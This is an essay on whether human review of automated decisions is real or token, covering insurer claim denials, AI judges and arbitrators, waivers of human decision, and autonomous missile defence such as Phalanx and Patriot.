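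The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, as claims review does. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the machine, and worse than the machine alone when the machine was better.

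The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and machines have improved greatly since then, which probably makes it harder for a reviewer to improve on their accuracy. For example, a reviewer might catch half of a machine's mistakes but also reverse 5% of its correct decisions. If the machine gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, the reviewer leaves 50 of those mistakes and adds 45, so the total falls from 100 to 95. If a better machine gets only 20 wrong, the same reviewer leaves 10 and adds 49, so the total rises from 20 to 59.

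As with the housing appeals, the review may still be worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wrongful payment. If the reviewer sees only refusals, an insurer could reasonably accept 49 unnecessary payments to correct 10 wrongful refusals when the claims are for cheap tests, but not when they are for operations costing $100,000 each.

Machines can save a great deal of human time without making the human reviewer useless, as a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows. Lång and colleagues (2023) reported on 80,000 women, half of whom had the usual reading by two radiologists. For the other half, an AI system scored each scan, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. With the AI system, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, 6.1 per 1,000 women against 5.1, without more false alarms. The system helped direct their attention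 to the scans most likely to show cancer, and a radiologist still looked properly at every scan. Cigna's doctors also reviewed cases selected by a system, but they had almost no time to look at them.

### What a reviewer is for

Accuracy is only one reason to employ a reviewer. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles a person may play. A reviewer may correct errors, keep things running when the system fails, give reasons for the result, protect the dignity of the person affected, or take responsibility. A reviewer may also signal that humans are still in charge, slow the process down, preserve a job that automation would otherwise remove, or help people deal with the machine. Crootof and her co-authors argue that lawmakers often require a human without saying which of these roles they want filled, and so fail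 to provide what the role needs.

The human reviewer's roles need very different amounts of time. A doctor can take legal responsibility in a second, since one who signs 50 refusals at once is still answerable for them. Correcting an error requires reading the file. Giving the patient a sense that someone has listened may require a conversation, even if it changes nothing. Slowing the process down necessarily takes time, because the human is there to reduce the machine's efficiency advantage. A 1.2-second review is most useful for the roles that benefit the company, because the signature makes the decision look like a doctor's.

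Ben Green thinks that this appearance does harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that most people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect. He argued that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed systems. The reviewer may also take the blame for a fault that belongs to whoever chose the machine. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

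That seems right as a test of whether oversight improves decisions, but it is less suited to the other roles. Even if an experiment showed that doctors add nothing to a machine's accuracy, a patient might still reasonably want a person to explain why the insurer will stop paying for her care. Given that result, though, the insurer could not present the conversation as a safeguard against mistakes.

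### Reviewing fewer cases properly

An insurer could try to escape the dilemma by having doctors review only the refusals that patients contest. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected patients to appeal about 5% of PxDx refusals. At that rate, 300,000 refusals would lead to 15,000 appeals. Spending half an hour on each appeal would take 7,500 hours, less than a third of the time needed to spend five minutes on every case.

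The saving depends on patients not appealing. PBS reported that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed only about 0.2% of them. Potter reports that about 12% of Medicare Advantage prior authorisation refusals were appealed in 2023, and that more than 80% of those appealed were overturned. Like the reversal rates in *Mathews*, the overturn rate doesn't show how many of all the refusals were wrong. Nor does the "90% error rate" that critics attribute to nH Predict, which comes from an allegation about appealed refusals.

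Even a much lower error rate leaves many people without help. If 10% of Cigna's 300,000 refusals were wrong, and 6,000 of those 30,000 patients appealed, a reviewer who decided every appeal correctly would still not help the other 24,000. A former Cigna executive told ProPublica that it makes financial sense for an insurer to refuse everything and see which claims come back.

AI may soon change this calculation by making it easier for patients to appeal. A current model can read a refusal letter, find the relevant policy and draft an appeal in about a minute. If that raised the appeal rate from 5% to 50%, spending half an hour on each appeal would take 75,000 hours, three times as long as spending five minutes on every refusal at the start. Reviewing only contested cases saves time because appealing is tedious and few patients do it, which may change once AI does the tedious part.

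Van Terheyden's appeal also shows that a second human reviewer does not always take a fresh look at a claim. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous vitamin D deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer finally found it medically necessary. A current AI model with access to his file would probably have noticed the circular reasoning at once. That is a good argument for using better machines, but California's rule would still require a clinician to make any refusal of the claims it covers.

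Sampling takes much less time than reviewing appeals. If doctors spent half an hour on each of 3,000 randomly chosen refusals, they would need 1,500 hours and could estimate the overall error rate to within about one percentage point. Spread evenly over 50 procedures, the sample would include 60 refusals for each. If half of the vitamin D refusals were wrong, the doctors would find about 30 errors among those 60, and the insurer could change the rule and reopen every refusal made under it. This kind of audit is Huq's preferred remedy. But if the mistakes are scattered, the sample corrects 300 of the 30,000 mistakes and does nothing for the other 29,700 patients.

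Whether real review is practical also depends on how many serious decisions an organisation makes. In September 2026 California enacted SB 947, which concerns discipline and dismissal at work, and in Britain Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights discussed token review in a report the same year. Real review is much easier for employers than for insurers. A company with 10,000 workers that dismisses 5% of them in a year makes 500 such decisions. Spending two hours on each would take 1,000 hours, or half of one manager's working year, and each worker has far more at stake than a $350 bill. An employer that gives those cases a few seconds can't plausibly blame the volume. But a manager whose own job depends on the company may need protection before she will overrule the software it bought.

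Regulators can find out whether a review is real, because companies often keep the evidence. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. Regulators could require insurers to report the average time per refusal and how often reviewers disagree with the machine. A reviewer who never disagrees may be working with an excellent machine or may not be reading the cases, so an insurer could test reviewers by slipping known mistakes into the queue, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto luggage scans. Adding 200 wrongful refusals to 300,000 would take little extra work, and if a doctor signed all 200, that would show the doctor was not reviewing the cases.

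## Court backlogs and proposals for AI judges

Refusing a claim in 1.2 seconds saves the insurer time, but when a court takes three years to decide a claim, the claimant bears the delay. Human rights law treats a long enough delay as a violation in itself, however the case ends. The state can therefore owe the claimant a prompt decision, and an argument for AI judges can start from the claimant's rights instead of the court's budget.

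### The right to a hearing within a reasonable time

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a fair and public hearing "within a reasonable time" by an independent and impartial tribunal. The European Court of Human Rights judges what is reasonable case by case, without a fixed limit. It considers how complex the case is, how the applicant and the authorities behaved, and what the applicant stands to lose, so courts must decide a custody dispute faster than a minor property dispute.

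Governments often defend delays by saying that their courts have too many cases. In *Zimmermann and Steiner v. Switzerland* (1983), two people who lived near Zurich airport had waited nearly three and a half years for the Swiss Federal Court to rule on their claim over noise and pollution. The European court accepted that a temporary backlog can excuse a delay if the state acts promptly to deal with it, for example by taking urgent cases first, but not once the overload has become a lasting feature of the system. It found that Switzerland had not done enough. In *Hussainara Khatoon v. State of Bihar* (1979), which concerned prisoners who had waited for trial longer than the maximum sentence for their alleged offences, India's Supreme Court held that a state cannot avoid its duty to provide speedy trials by pleading lack of money.

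Canada's Supreme Court set specific time limits for criminal trials in *R. v. Jordan* (2016). Most trials must end within 18 months in provincial courts and 30 months in superior courts, and chronic overload doesn't justify taking longer. If the state takes longer without a good excuse, the court ends the prosecution. This protects the accused, but it also means that the victim in an assault case, for example, never gets a verdict.

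These rulings require a state to organise its courts so that cases finish in time, but let it choose how. It can appoint more judges, simplify its procedures or use machines. The right to a timely hearing is therefore a reason for AI judges only if the other methods are unavailable or worse. And if a state can't excuse delay by pointing to a backlog it created, it would be odd to let it use that backlog to justify not providing a human judge.

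### How long the queues are

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas cites backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, figures taken from a book published in 2019. India's National Judicial Data Grid showed more than 50 million pending cases in 2025, and Brazil's National Council of Justice counted about 80 million at the end of 2024. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had about 77,000 open cases in March 2025, roughly double the number before the pandemic.

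These totals don't show how long anyone waits, because that also depends on how quickly the courts work. A court with 300,000 pending cases that decides 100,000 a year has a three-year queue. If it receives 105,000 new cases a year, the queue grows by 5,000 a year, and a 5% increase in capacity would stop the growth. To reduce the wait to about a year, the court would also have to clear some 200,000 old cases, but only once. It could use machines for that and rely on slightly more judges afterwards, so the backlog alone doesn't justify permanently replacing judges with machines.

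Some courts already use AI to save time without letting it give judgment. Stern, a judge of the New South Wales Court of Appeal, describes several examples in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court uses VICTOR to help filter appeals by whether they raise issues of wide importance. Some Chinese courts use Phoenix, which drafts judgments for a judge to review and sign. Phoenix has reportedly handled more than 15,000 cases and increased efficiency by nearly 40%. Stern warns of "technology creep", because a tool that sorts appeals or drafts judgments can influence the outcome even if the court classes it as administrative support.

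### Three years or tomorrow

Suppose 10,000 workers are suing for unpaid wages in a court that would take three years to decide all their cases. Its judges get 8% of cases wrong, and an AI judge would get 10% wrong. The court could keep its judges, give every case to the AI, or let the AI rule tomorrow and allow either side to appeal to a human judge. Suppose 1,600 parties would appeal under the third option, including the losers in 800 of the AI's 1,000 wrong rulings.

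| | Judges only | Machine only | Machine, then appeal to a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases judges hear | 10,000 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Longest wait for a first ruling | Three years | One day | One day |
| Longest wait for a final ruling | Three years | One day | Under six months |
| Wrong results | 800 | 1,000 | 328 |

The third arrangement gives the fewest wrong results even though the machine is less accurate than the judges. The judges correct 736 of the 800 mistakes that reach them but also reverse 64 correct rulings, and another 200 mistakes are never appealed. This assumes that judges look at each appeal afresh, which the health insurance cases give some reason to doubt. It also assumes that most people accept the machine's ruling, because an appeal in every case would bring back the three-year queue.

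With the machine, the worker gets an answer almost three years sooner than with judges alone. But her employer has the same right to a fair hearing and may prefer a judge, either sincerely or because he owes the money and wants to delay paying. The conflict is therefore between two litigants as well as between a litigant and the state. An appeal within six months gives each of them most of what they can reasonably ask for, if the court can undo the first ruling. An employer who wins on appeal can recover the wages if the worker still has them, but a court cannot give a defendant back six months spent in prison on a machine's verdict.

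*The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (Meliniotis, 2026) describes an online service for money claims in England that already uses an algorithm for one limited decision. When a defendant admits a debt but asks for time to pay, the algorithm sets the instalments. Anyone dissatisfied can ask a judge to reconsider. The algorithm doesn't decide who is right, because the defendant has already admitted owing the money.

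This would not satisfy everyone who believes in a right to a human decision. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* interview, Tasioulas says he understands the right primarily as a right to have a human make the decision, not as a right to appeal a machine's decision. He adds that the right obviously doesn't cover every decision, and that the difficulty is working out which ones it does.

### Judging the judge by the result

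In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh proposed testing AI judges by having a panel of expert lawyers compare opinions written by machines and by human judges. If the panel found the machine's opinions at least as persuasive, Volokh would in principle let the machine decide cases. Tasioulas quotes his view that "what matters is the result, not the process". On this view, the machine need not follow legal rules internally, as long as its opinions satisfy people who expect them to be consistent with those rules. If the machine is also cheaper and quicker, Volokh sees no further reason to insist on a human.

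Richard Susskind, who writes about the future of courts, calls a similar approach "outcome-thinking". He thinks it is a fallacy to assume that a machine must copy how people work to do their work.

In Volokh's view, a machine's speed and lower cost count in its favour only if its judgments are as good as human ones. However, his test measures persuasiveness, and an opinion can be persuasive because it leaves out a document that would have changed the result. To catch this, the panel would need to read the case file too, and a losing party would probably spot the omission before the panel did.

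Supporters of AI judges also point to consistency. Tasioulas cites a study of randomly assigned American asylum cases, discussed by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and his co-authors, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Sunstein argues that an algorithm would treat identical applications the same way. That would be an improvement for an applicant assigned to the 5% judge, but an algorithm that admitted only 5% of all applicants would also be consistent.

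Language models can also be inconsistent. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) cites tests by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which older models chose different winners when given the same dispute again. Some did so in up to half of the disputes, even at the setting intended to minimise randomness. A court could settle on one ruling per case, but that would hide the instability from the litigants without removing it.

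### Federal judges and language models on the same cases

Posner and Saran have compared language models with American federal judges in two experiments. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used an appeal by a military commander convicted of helping others to commit war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. An earlier study had given the same case to 31 judges, varying the precedent and the description of the defendant. The precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. The defendant either deeply regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation afterwards, or mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

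The defendant's remorse had no legal bearing on the appeal, but the judges tended to favour him when he was sympathetic and to give the precedent little weight. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, followed the precedent and ignored his remorse, much as law students had.

The second experiment in *Silicon Formalism* used a more ordinary case. A passenger, badly hurt in a car crash, was suing the friend who had been driving. Her damages for pain and suffering came to $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law didn't, so participants had to decide which state's law applied. Some had to follow a fixed rule from Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others followed a looser standard from South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state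 where both people lived. They also varied where the crash happened and which party seemed more deserving.

The 61 judges, who had 50 minutes each, chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, barely better than chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly every time. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party in this case.

If these results hold more widely, people may not have to choose between a fast decision and a lawful one. But Posner and Saran caution that a judge who departed from the expected answer under South Dakota's standard may not have made an error, because the standard leaves room for discretion. Many legal scholars also think that judges should sometimes bend a rule to avoid injustice, and that the law develops partly because they do. If those scholars are right, Posner and Saran suggest, a machine that always follows the formal law could endanger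 the rule of law. The objection is weaker for Wyoming's rule, which leaves very little to interpret, and a litigant who relied on the published law would have good reason to prefer GPT-5 in a case under that rule.

Neither experiment applied Volokh's test, because no panel compared the opinions. Posner and Saran cite a study by Nyarko and colleagues that comes closer. In it, law professors preferred a language model's answers over other professors' answers to students' questions about contract law.

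### Explanation, answerability and reciprocity

Tasioulas replies that how a court reaches its decision matters as well as what it decides. He begins with Plato's comparison of two kinds of doctor. The doctor who treats slaves hurries from patient to patient, prescribes by trial and error and explains nothing. The doctor who treats free citizens learns from the patient, explains the illness and prescribes only with consent. Even if both cured the same number of people, the second would show more respect for the patient as someone who can reason. Tasioulas argues that law should show the same respect, and that replacing judges with machines threatens that respect in three ways.

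One objection concerns explanation. A machine's reasoning may be secret, too technical for most people to follow, or of the wrong kind. For example, a program called Lex Machina predicts the outcome of patent cases from facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. This may be useful to a lawyer, but it wouldn't justify ruling against anyone. Even if a machine writes proper legal reasons, Tasioulas objects that they may have played no part in producing the result, which makes them "fool's gold".

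This was a strong objection to the systems of 2021, when he gave the lecture on which the chapter is based. Current models write legal reasons that a litigant can read and dispute, but it is still unclear what caused the decision. Posner and Saran's design provides a partial test. GPT-5's answer changed whenever the legally relevant facts changed, but not when only the parties' personal circumstances changed. This is what one would expect if the law determined the result, at least in that simple dispute. It is hard to tell from the same test what determined the judges' decisions.

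Stern raises the further difficulty that juries give no reasons, yet most people accept their verdicts. She suggests that the real problem with machine judgment may be that it lacks any human and moral framework. If so, the argument for a human decision depends mostly on Tasioulas's other two values.

The second value is answerability. A human judge can commit herself to following the law and stand behind her ruling in a particular case. The designers of an AI judge are responsible for it only in a general way, to everyone it affects. None of them has considered this worker's claim and concluded that she should lose. Tasioulas mentions the psychologist Mandeep Dhami's report that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even when they knew the human might make more errors. He thinks their preference reflects something valuable, though Dhami herself would choose the algorithm.

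Answerability in this sense requires someone who has to live with the decision afterwards and whose colleagues can criticise her for it. It is unclear whether anything a model does amounts to this. The requirement doesn't depend on machines being unable to reason about right and wrong, since current models can argue that a law is unjust or decline to help apply it. It also differs from legal liability, because people can rarely sue a judge over a ruling.

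The third value is reciprocity. In a trial, the judge and the parties reason together about a law that binds all of them. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make the related argument that those who judge others should be subject to judgment themselves. A judge who sends someone to prison could in principle go to prison too. This seems important in a criminal trial but much less so in an invoice dispute between two construction companies.

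Actual courts often fall well short of this ideal, particularly when they have a backlog. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (Pasquale, 2021) describes a 2003 ruling in which a federal appeals court accepted brief reviews of immigration cases. A member of the appeals board had dealt with more than 50 cases in one day, spending an average of ten minutes on each. The board member was human but worked more like Plato's hurried doctor. Tasioulas answers that a human judge could at least give a proper explanation and take responsibility, and that this possibility is itself worth having. It is probably worth more to a society that intends to hire more judges than to an immigrant whose case has already been decided in ten minutes.

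Tasioulas says in his summary that these values do not by themselves show that AI judges can "never, in any context, properly replace human judges". He accepts that a machine's consistency and efficiency count in support of using it, and thinks the balance will vary with the kind of case.

### People who get no hearing now

Many people already have no access to a judge. Tasioulas cites research by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, which found that only 46% of the world's population lives under the protection of the law. Someone who can't afford to sue gets no explanation from a court, no decision that anyone answers for and no reciprocity. A machine that heard her case, applied the law and gave reasons would provide some of this, and she would give up nothing in return.

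Suppose that 1,000 tenants have lost their deposits unfairly, and that 100 of them sue while 900 give up. A hearing before a judge costs the state £500, and a machine hearing costs £5. The state now spends £50,000. Offering the other 900 a machine hearing would add £4,500, or 9%, and nobody would lose a hearing before a judge. Access to justice is an excellent argument for that change. Moving the first 100 to the machine as well would reduce the total from £54,500 to £5,000, but the £49,500 saving would not give any more tenants a hearing.

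If the budget can't grow, the state has to move some of the 100 people who have judges now to the machine. It would need to move only ten, because that frees £5,000, enough to pay for machine hearings for them and the other 900. It is hard to believe that ten human hearings about deposits are worth more than 900 people having any hearing at all. The state could ask for volunteers or choose ten cases with clear facts. So access can outweigh process values in a dispute like this, but it justifies removing far fewer judges than a government might like.

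The argument is much weaker when the stakes are higher. If the 1,000 people faced prison, a state that could afford only 100 proper trials would have to stop prosecuting most of them. Canada's courts would require this once the time limit had passed. The state could not use machines to convict the rest, because a person whom nobody prosecutes doesn't need a hearing.

A cheap second tier also creates a political risk. If poor people use machines and rich people keep judges, the most influential voters have little reason to demand better machines, and the government has little reason to hire judges for everyone else. One precaution would be to assign cases by what is at stake and never by what the parties can pay, so that a wealthy landlord gets the same machine as his tenant.

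### What people say they would accept

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested whether people regard AI judges as unfair. In two experiments, participants read about legal proceedings, such as a bail hearing or a refund dispute, and rated how fair the procedure was. The researchers varied whether the judge was human or machine, whether the person affected had a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to interpret.

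People rated human judges as fairer than machines, but they rated a machine that offered a hearing and an interpretable decision about as fair as a human who offered neither. They seemed to prefer humans mainly because they believed human judges would be more accurate and thorough, rather than because they doubted that a machine would let people speak. If so, some of that preference may fade as people learn how accurate the machines are.

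A conjoint survey measures such trade-offs more directly. Respondents choose repeatedly between two systems whose features vary at random, and the researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice. Suppose having a human decide makes people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and each month cut from the wait adds two points. The average respondent would accept a machine's decision if it came more than six months sooner.

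A similar British survey by Laszlo Horvath and colleagues, *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (2023), asked about immigration visas and parking permits rather than court cases. More human involvement generally made AI more acceptable, but it had less effect on whether people thought the process was fair. For parking permits, respondents preferred a limited human role to one with a lot of discretion. Lower cost, higher accuracy and a chance to appeal also made a system more acceptable, so people evidently don't see human involvement as irreplaceable.

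Even a perfect survey wouldn't show what a court owes anyone. Most respondents are not waiting for a judgment, and those who are might answer differently. If 70% would rather have a machine decide tomorrow than wait for a judge, that is a good reason to offer them the machine, but not to impose it on the other 30%. Widespread unease about AI judges doesn't prove that using them wrongs anyone, since people may be mistaken about how often AI judges err. A person's preference carries more weight in her own case, which raises the question of whether she may give up a human decision for a faster one.

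### Agreeing to an AI arbitrator

Businesses already give up a court hearing when they agree to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator settles the dispute. On 3 November 2025, the American Arbitration Association made an AI arbitrator available for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. According to its announcement, AAA-ICDR (2025), both sides must opt in. They check the AI's summary of their submissions, and a human arbitrator then reviews the proposed outcome, revises it if necessary and issues the award.

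AAA-ICDR's web page *AI Arbitrator* advertises costs 35–45% lower and resolution 20–25% faster. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports that an award should take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a larger time saving than AAA-ICDR advertises. Human review keeps either gain in speed modest by the standards of AI, since a current model could read the documents and draft an award within minutes.

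Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued an award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Once a dispute has begun, one side usually owes money and gains from delay, so a faster process appeals mainly to the other. Both sides agree more readily when they sign the contract, before either knows who would gain from delay, but that is also when they think least about how a dispute would end.

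These parties waive only part of a human decision. A human still issues the award, but he works through the file with an AI's analysis already in front of him. Meliniotis thinks this is a serious loss, because the AI's summary already reflects a selection of which delays matter and which documents are central, and a busy arbitrator may issue a decision that isn't really his own. Meliniotis would confine AI to clerical work and help in wording conclusions that the arbitrator has reached independently. This would protect human judgment but lose most of the time savings.

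In a Canadian case, an arbitrator used AI without the parties' agreement. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning. An association of care providers and one of its members had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from Quebec's health authority. The arbitrator rejected the claim as too late, relying on legal authorities that an AI tool had invented. As Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains, the Quebec Superior Court held in April 2026 that parties who choose an arbitrator may expect that person to decide. The court didn't forbid arbitrators to use AI, and the award might have survived if he had checked the sources. The parties had to find a new arbitrator and start again, regardless of any time he had saved.

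Meliniotis argues that English courts should refuse to enforce a fully automated award even if both parties agreed to it. Parties can waive written reasons, but in this view they can't waive a responsible human author, because the state should not use force to carry out a decision that no person will answer for. A contract may tie a price to an inflation index, since the index supplies a fact and doesn't decide who is right. The parties may also have a machine assess the dispute and then settle on the terms it suggests, but they may not promise in advance to obey its decision.

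A court with a backlog could promptly send both sides a machine's proposed judgment and make it binding only if neither objected within a month. Those who expected a judge to reach the same result could settle and save their legal costs, and the rest would keep their place in the queue. Stern reports that Singapore's judges are considering something similar, which would give parties a first indication of the likely outcome in some high-volume cases. Two companies with lawyers can already agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin, so it is hard to see why the state should forbid them to commit to a machine's judgment before seeing it.

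### When the state offers the bargain

The case against waiver is much stronger when one party is the state and the other needs its help. Pasquale imagines a disability program that offers claimants an extra $20 a month if they let the state monitor their social media and let a machine end their benefits, without appeal, if it finds them fit for work. Pasquale thinks courts should refuse to enforce such deals, because in all but trivial or routine cases due process should guarantee a chance to explain one's case, a human decision-maker, an explanation and an appeal.

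Over five years, the extra $20 a month comes to $1,200. Suppose a claimant receives $1,200 a month in benefits, and a wrongful termination would cost her two years of them, or $28,800. If there is a 2% chance of this in the five years, her expected loss is $576 and the deal looks profitable. If the chance is 5%, her expected loss is $1,440, which is more than she gains. She can't tell which is correct because she doesn't have the state's error figures. Pasquale draws on the legal scholar Daniel Farber, who accepts many trades of this kind but thinks courts should block those where one side lacks important information. Pasquale adds that someone in desperate need may be unable to think through what she is giving up.

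The deal can also harm people who refuse it. If 30 of 1,000 claimants are ineligible, and 90% of the eligible claimants accept but only half of the ineligible ones do, then 97 eligible and 15 ineligible claimants will refuse. Of those who refuse, 13% are ineligible, compared with 3% of all claimants, so a fraud-detection program will learn to treat refusal as suspicious. The next claimant may then accept just to avoid suspicion, even if she would much rather keep her appeal. Economists call this unravelling. A law could forbid agencies to use refusals as evidence, but Pasquale worries that opaque systems may do so without anyone noticing.

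Delay makes these bargains more tempting. Pasquale notes that Americans who are clearly entitled to disability benefits can face long waits, so an offer of quicker payment in exchange for automated decisions may look humane. But if the state already owes a claimant a decision within a reasonable time, it is asking her to give up a human decision to get something she is entitled to anyway. One way to test such an offer is to ask whether she would still accept it if the human decision came on time. If she would choose the machine over a judge who could see her next month, she probably just wants a quick answer. If she would choose it only over a judge who could see her in three years, she is accepting it more because of the wait than because she prefers a machine.

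However, if courts refused every such bargain to protect her rights, she would remain in that queue and might lose her home while she waited. A better compromise would let her waive her right to a human first decision but not her right to a human appeal. She could get the machine's decision tomorrow and still appeal to a human judge after seeing it. The state would save less than under Pasquale's imagined contract, because it would have to employ enough judges to hear the appeals within six months.

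## Missile defence and decisions too fast for a person

Someone who loses a claim decided by a machine can ask a judge to review it later, but no review can undo a shot that has destroyed its target. A ship's crew under missile attack may also have no time to consider the shot before firing. A missile that first appears on radar 10 km away arrives in about 33 seconds at 300 metres a second, and in about 11 seconds at 900.

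The crew can't spend all of those seconds deciding. Suppose the ship has to hit the missile at least 2 km away, its interceptor takes three seconds to get there, and the radar needs another three to confirm that the object is real. That leaves an operator about 20 seconds to decide on the slower missile and less than three on the faster one. If ten slow missiles arrive together, she has two seconds for each, hardly longer than Cigna's doctors spent on a refusal.

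In most of the earlier cases, time was short because there were too few staff, and the state or the company could have hired more. Extra operators would help against the ten slow missiles, but no person can reliably make a life-or-death decision in under three seconds.

### Authorising fire in advance

Since 1980, American warships have carried Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile without anyone pulling a trigger. The Aegis system on larger warships and the land-based Patriot system, which protects troops and cities, can also fire automatically. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, counts at least 30 countries with similar defences.

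These systems usually have several modes. In the slower ones, a person approves each shot. In automatic mode, the crew sets the criteria for a threat beforehand, such as speed, height, course and failure to answer a friendly identification signal. The system then fires at anything that meets them unless someone stops it, so the operator is "on the loop".

A supervisor can rarely prevent the first mistake. If the system engages a new target every two seconds, and she needs five seconds to see that it is shooting at the wrong things, it will have fired at three of them before she stops it, though she can still save the fourth. Supervision therefore protects people mainly against a run of mistakes, like the one that continued for years in Robodebt.

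A commander who switches on automatic mode only when an attack seems likely does more to protect airline passengers than a supervisor who has three seconds to intervene. If four airliners an hour cross the area, ten minutes in automatic mode puts fewer than one of them at risk on average, while a whole day puts 96 at risk.

### What "ought implies can" proves

Philosophers usually credit Immanuel Kant with the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If no person can make the decision in three seconds, it seems correct that nobody has a duty to make it in that time, and that nobody has a right to have a person do so.

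The lack of time for a human decision doesn't by itself permit the ship to fire without one. A surgeon has no duty to obtain consent from an unconscious patient, because she can't, but she may perform only the treatment that the emergency justifies. A crew, moreover, can always obey a rule against firing without a human decision, by not firing. If it does, 200 sailors might die, which is an excellent reason to reject the rule when the target is a missile with nobody aboard. But that reason is self-defence rather than impossibility, and it depends on who would die on each side. It would be much weaker if the object on the radar could easily be an airliner.

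People sometimes cause their own inability. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagined a man who promises to meet a friend at six but goes to a five o'clock film too far away to get back in time. By half past five he can't keep his promise, but his friend still has a complaint. Detecting the faster missile at 100 km, perhaps from an aircraft, would give a navy 111 seconds instead of 11. A navy that went without the aircraft to save money is in a similar position to a state that creates a backlog and then pleads a shortage of judges. Many navies don't have that option, though, and a missile that skims the waves is hard to see early.

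The principle applies only to the moment of firing. Commanders have hours or weeks to decide where to send the ship, when to allow automatic fire and against what. Huq asked why the timing of human judgment should matter, and here the earlier decisions are the only ones a person can make. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks argues that the term "loop" implies continuous supervision that even conventional weapons lack, and that policy should emphasise the person who authorises force before deployment. However, that person approves a class of targets without seeing the particular object, so how well the decision protects a pilot depends on how well someone defined the class.

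### The exemption in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The military generally needs approval from three senior officials before developing such a weapon and again before putting it into use.

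The directive waives this senior review for operator-supervised systems that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided the systems target equipment rather than people. "Time-critical" refers to speed and "saturation" to volume, so the exemption gives weight to two parts of the efficiency gap.

Efficiency carries only limited weight here, because the exempt systems still need testing and legal review. Like all other systems the directive covers, they must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not make clear what counts as appropriate or who decides.

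A missile's speed is also an odd justification for this exemption. It explains why the firing has to be automatic, but the senior officials would do their work months or years before any missile arrived. A better justification is that these defences are familiar, stay close to what they protect and shoot mostly at objects with nobody inside. Another exemption in the directive covers the defence of drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and it doesn't require the attack to be time-critical. Breaking Defense reports the analyst Zachary Kallenborn's view that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

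The directive doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, though it requires senior review of them. Even officers have misunderstood this. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, says a colonel was wrong when he said in 2021 that policy required a human to authorise each engagement at some point in the decision cycle.

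### Why people are a different kind of target

In an earlier version of the directive, the Department of Defense drew the distinction more bluntly, allowing supervised local defence "with the exception of selecting humans as targets".

One reason to treat people differently from missiles is that a missile has no right to a human decision. Another is that a person's status under the law of war can change quickly. A soldier may be a lawful target one minute and protected the next, because he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Speed and course are good evidence that an object is a missile but very poor evidence of whether a person is surrendering. People on foot also approach slowly, which often leaves time for someone to look, although a gunman in a doorway may leave almost none.

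However, materiel can have people inside it. The US military's definition of the word includes ships, tanks and aircraft, so a system that fires only at materiel can still kill a pilot, who has the same interest in a careful decision as a person on the ground.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, in the first week of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait. Both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

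A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot crew that shot down an RAF Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It found that the battery's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, not just Iraq's. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery was working without its full communications equipment. The crew had learned to react quickly and to trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

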